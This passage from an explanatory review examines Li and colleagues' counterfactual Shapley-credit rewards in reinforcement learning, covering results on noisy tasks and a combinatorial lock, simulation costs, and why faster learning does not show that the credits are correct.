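Li and colleagues tested their counterfactual Shapley credits as rewards for single agents. Their algorithm replaces the reward at each step with the credit for that step's action. It also stores past episodes and replays the parts with the largest credits more often.

The main test was the 100-step version of the skill-or-luck task, with 50 random seeds for each setting. A run succeeded if the agent chose the right action with a probability above 0.9 wherever its choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row. Without added noise, several existing methods did as well as the new one or better. When every step's reward had noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method did best, while standard PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, failed.

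The difference was larger in a second noisy task, where only the first of 100 actions matters. Choosing that action correctly adds 1 to the reward at the end, while every step has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58%, and PPO in about 5%.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to noise shared by the recorded run and its counterfactual version, which cancels when one subtracts their returns. This is a good reason to expect faster learning, but it doesn't fit the simulation rules in the same paper, which draw new noise once the state or the action has changed. After a different first action, nearly all the noise would be new. With the discount factor of 0.99, the total noise would be well over a hundred times as large as the effect of the first action. The perfect score therefore suggests that the experiments shared at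 least some of the noise. If so, the advantage depends on a simulator that can repeat the same noise after an action has changed.

The combinatorial lock tests delayed rewards instead of noise. The agent has to choose the correct action up to 25 times in a row, with no reward until the end, and at every step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode for about half the reward. Li and colleagues ran 20 seeds for each lock length and started every run with one perfect episode, so the test measures how well a method learns from a success it didn't have to find. Only their full method still worked beyond 10 steps, and it became less reliable on the longest locks.

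On these longer chains, the Shapley credits failed without the special replay, and PPO failed even with it. The result therefore shouldn't be attributed to Shapley credit alone.

The extra simulation can also cancel the method's advantage. On the skill-or-luck task, each episode needs one counterfactual run, which doubles the simulation per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On the lock, each episode needs 16 counterfactual runs, which makes 17 times as much simulation per episode. The method did better there when measured by episodes, but not when measured by total simulated steps. It also requires an environment that can be reset, which rules out many real warehouses.

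### Why faster learning does not validate the credits

Li and colleagues prove that, on average, their credits change the policy in the same direction as the ordinary returns do. This means that training with the credits doesn't favour a different policy, but also that a learning curve can't show whether the credits for a particular episode are right.

On the luck branch, for example, the three models of the coin give the last action different credits in a single episode, but the credits average zero over many episodes under all three, so a learner gets the same average signal from each. One model may lead to faster learning because its credits vary less, but it could still misdescribe how the coin works and give the wrong credit for every lucky win.

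An action's credit also differs from its effect on learning. Suppose B has learned to lift the parcel every time. With "wait" as the baseline, B's lift still gets a credit of 5 on the morning when C waited, but B can learn nothing more from it because its probability of lifting is already 1. Earlier in training, an attempt that earned no reward may have changed B's policy a lot.

To test whether a credit explains what an agent learned, one would have to change that credit or remove that episode, train again, and see whether the policy changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on sets of records, and their predictions were only slightly better than chance. The comparisons of learning speed instead change the credit for every action in every episode at once.
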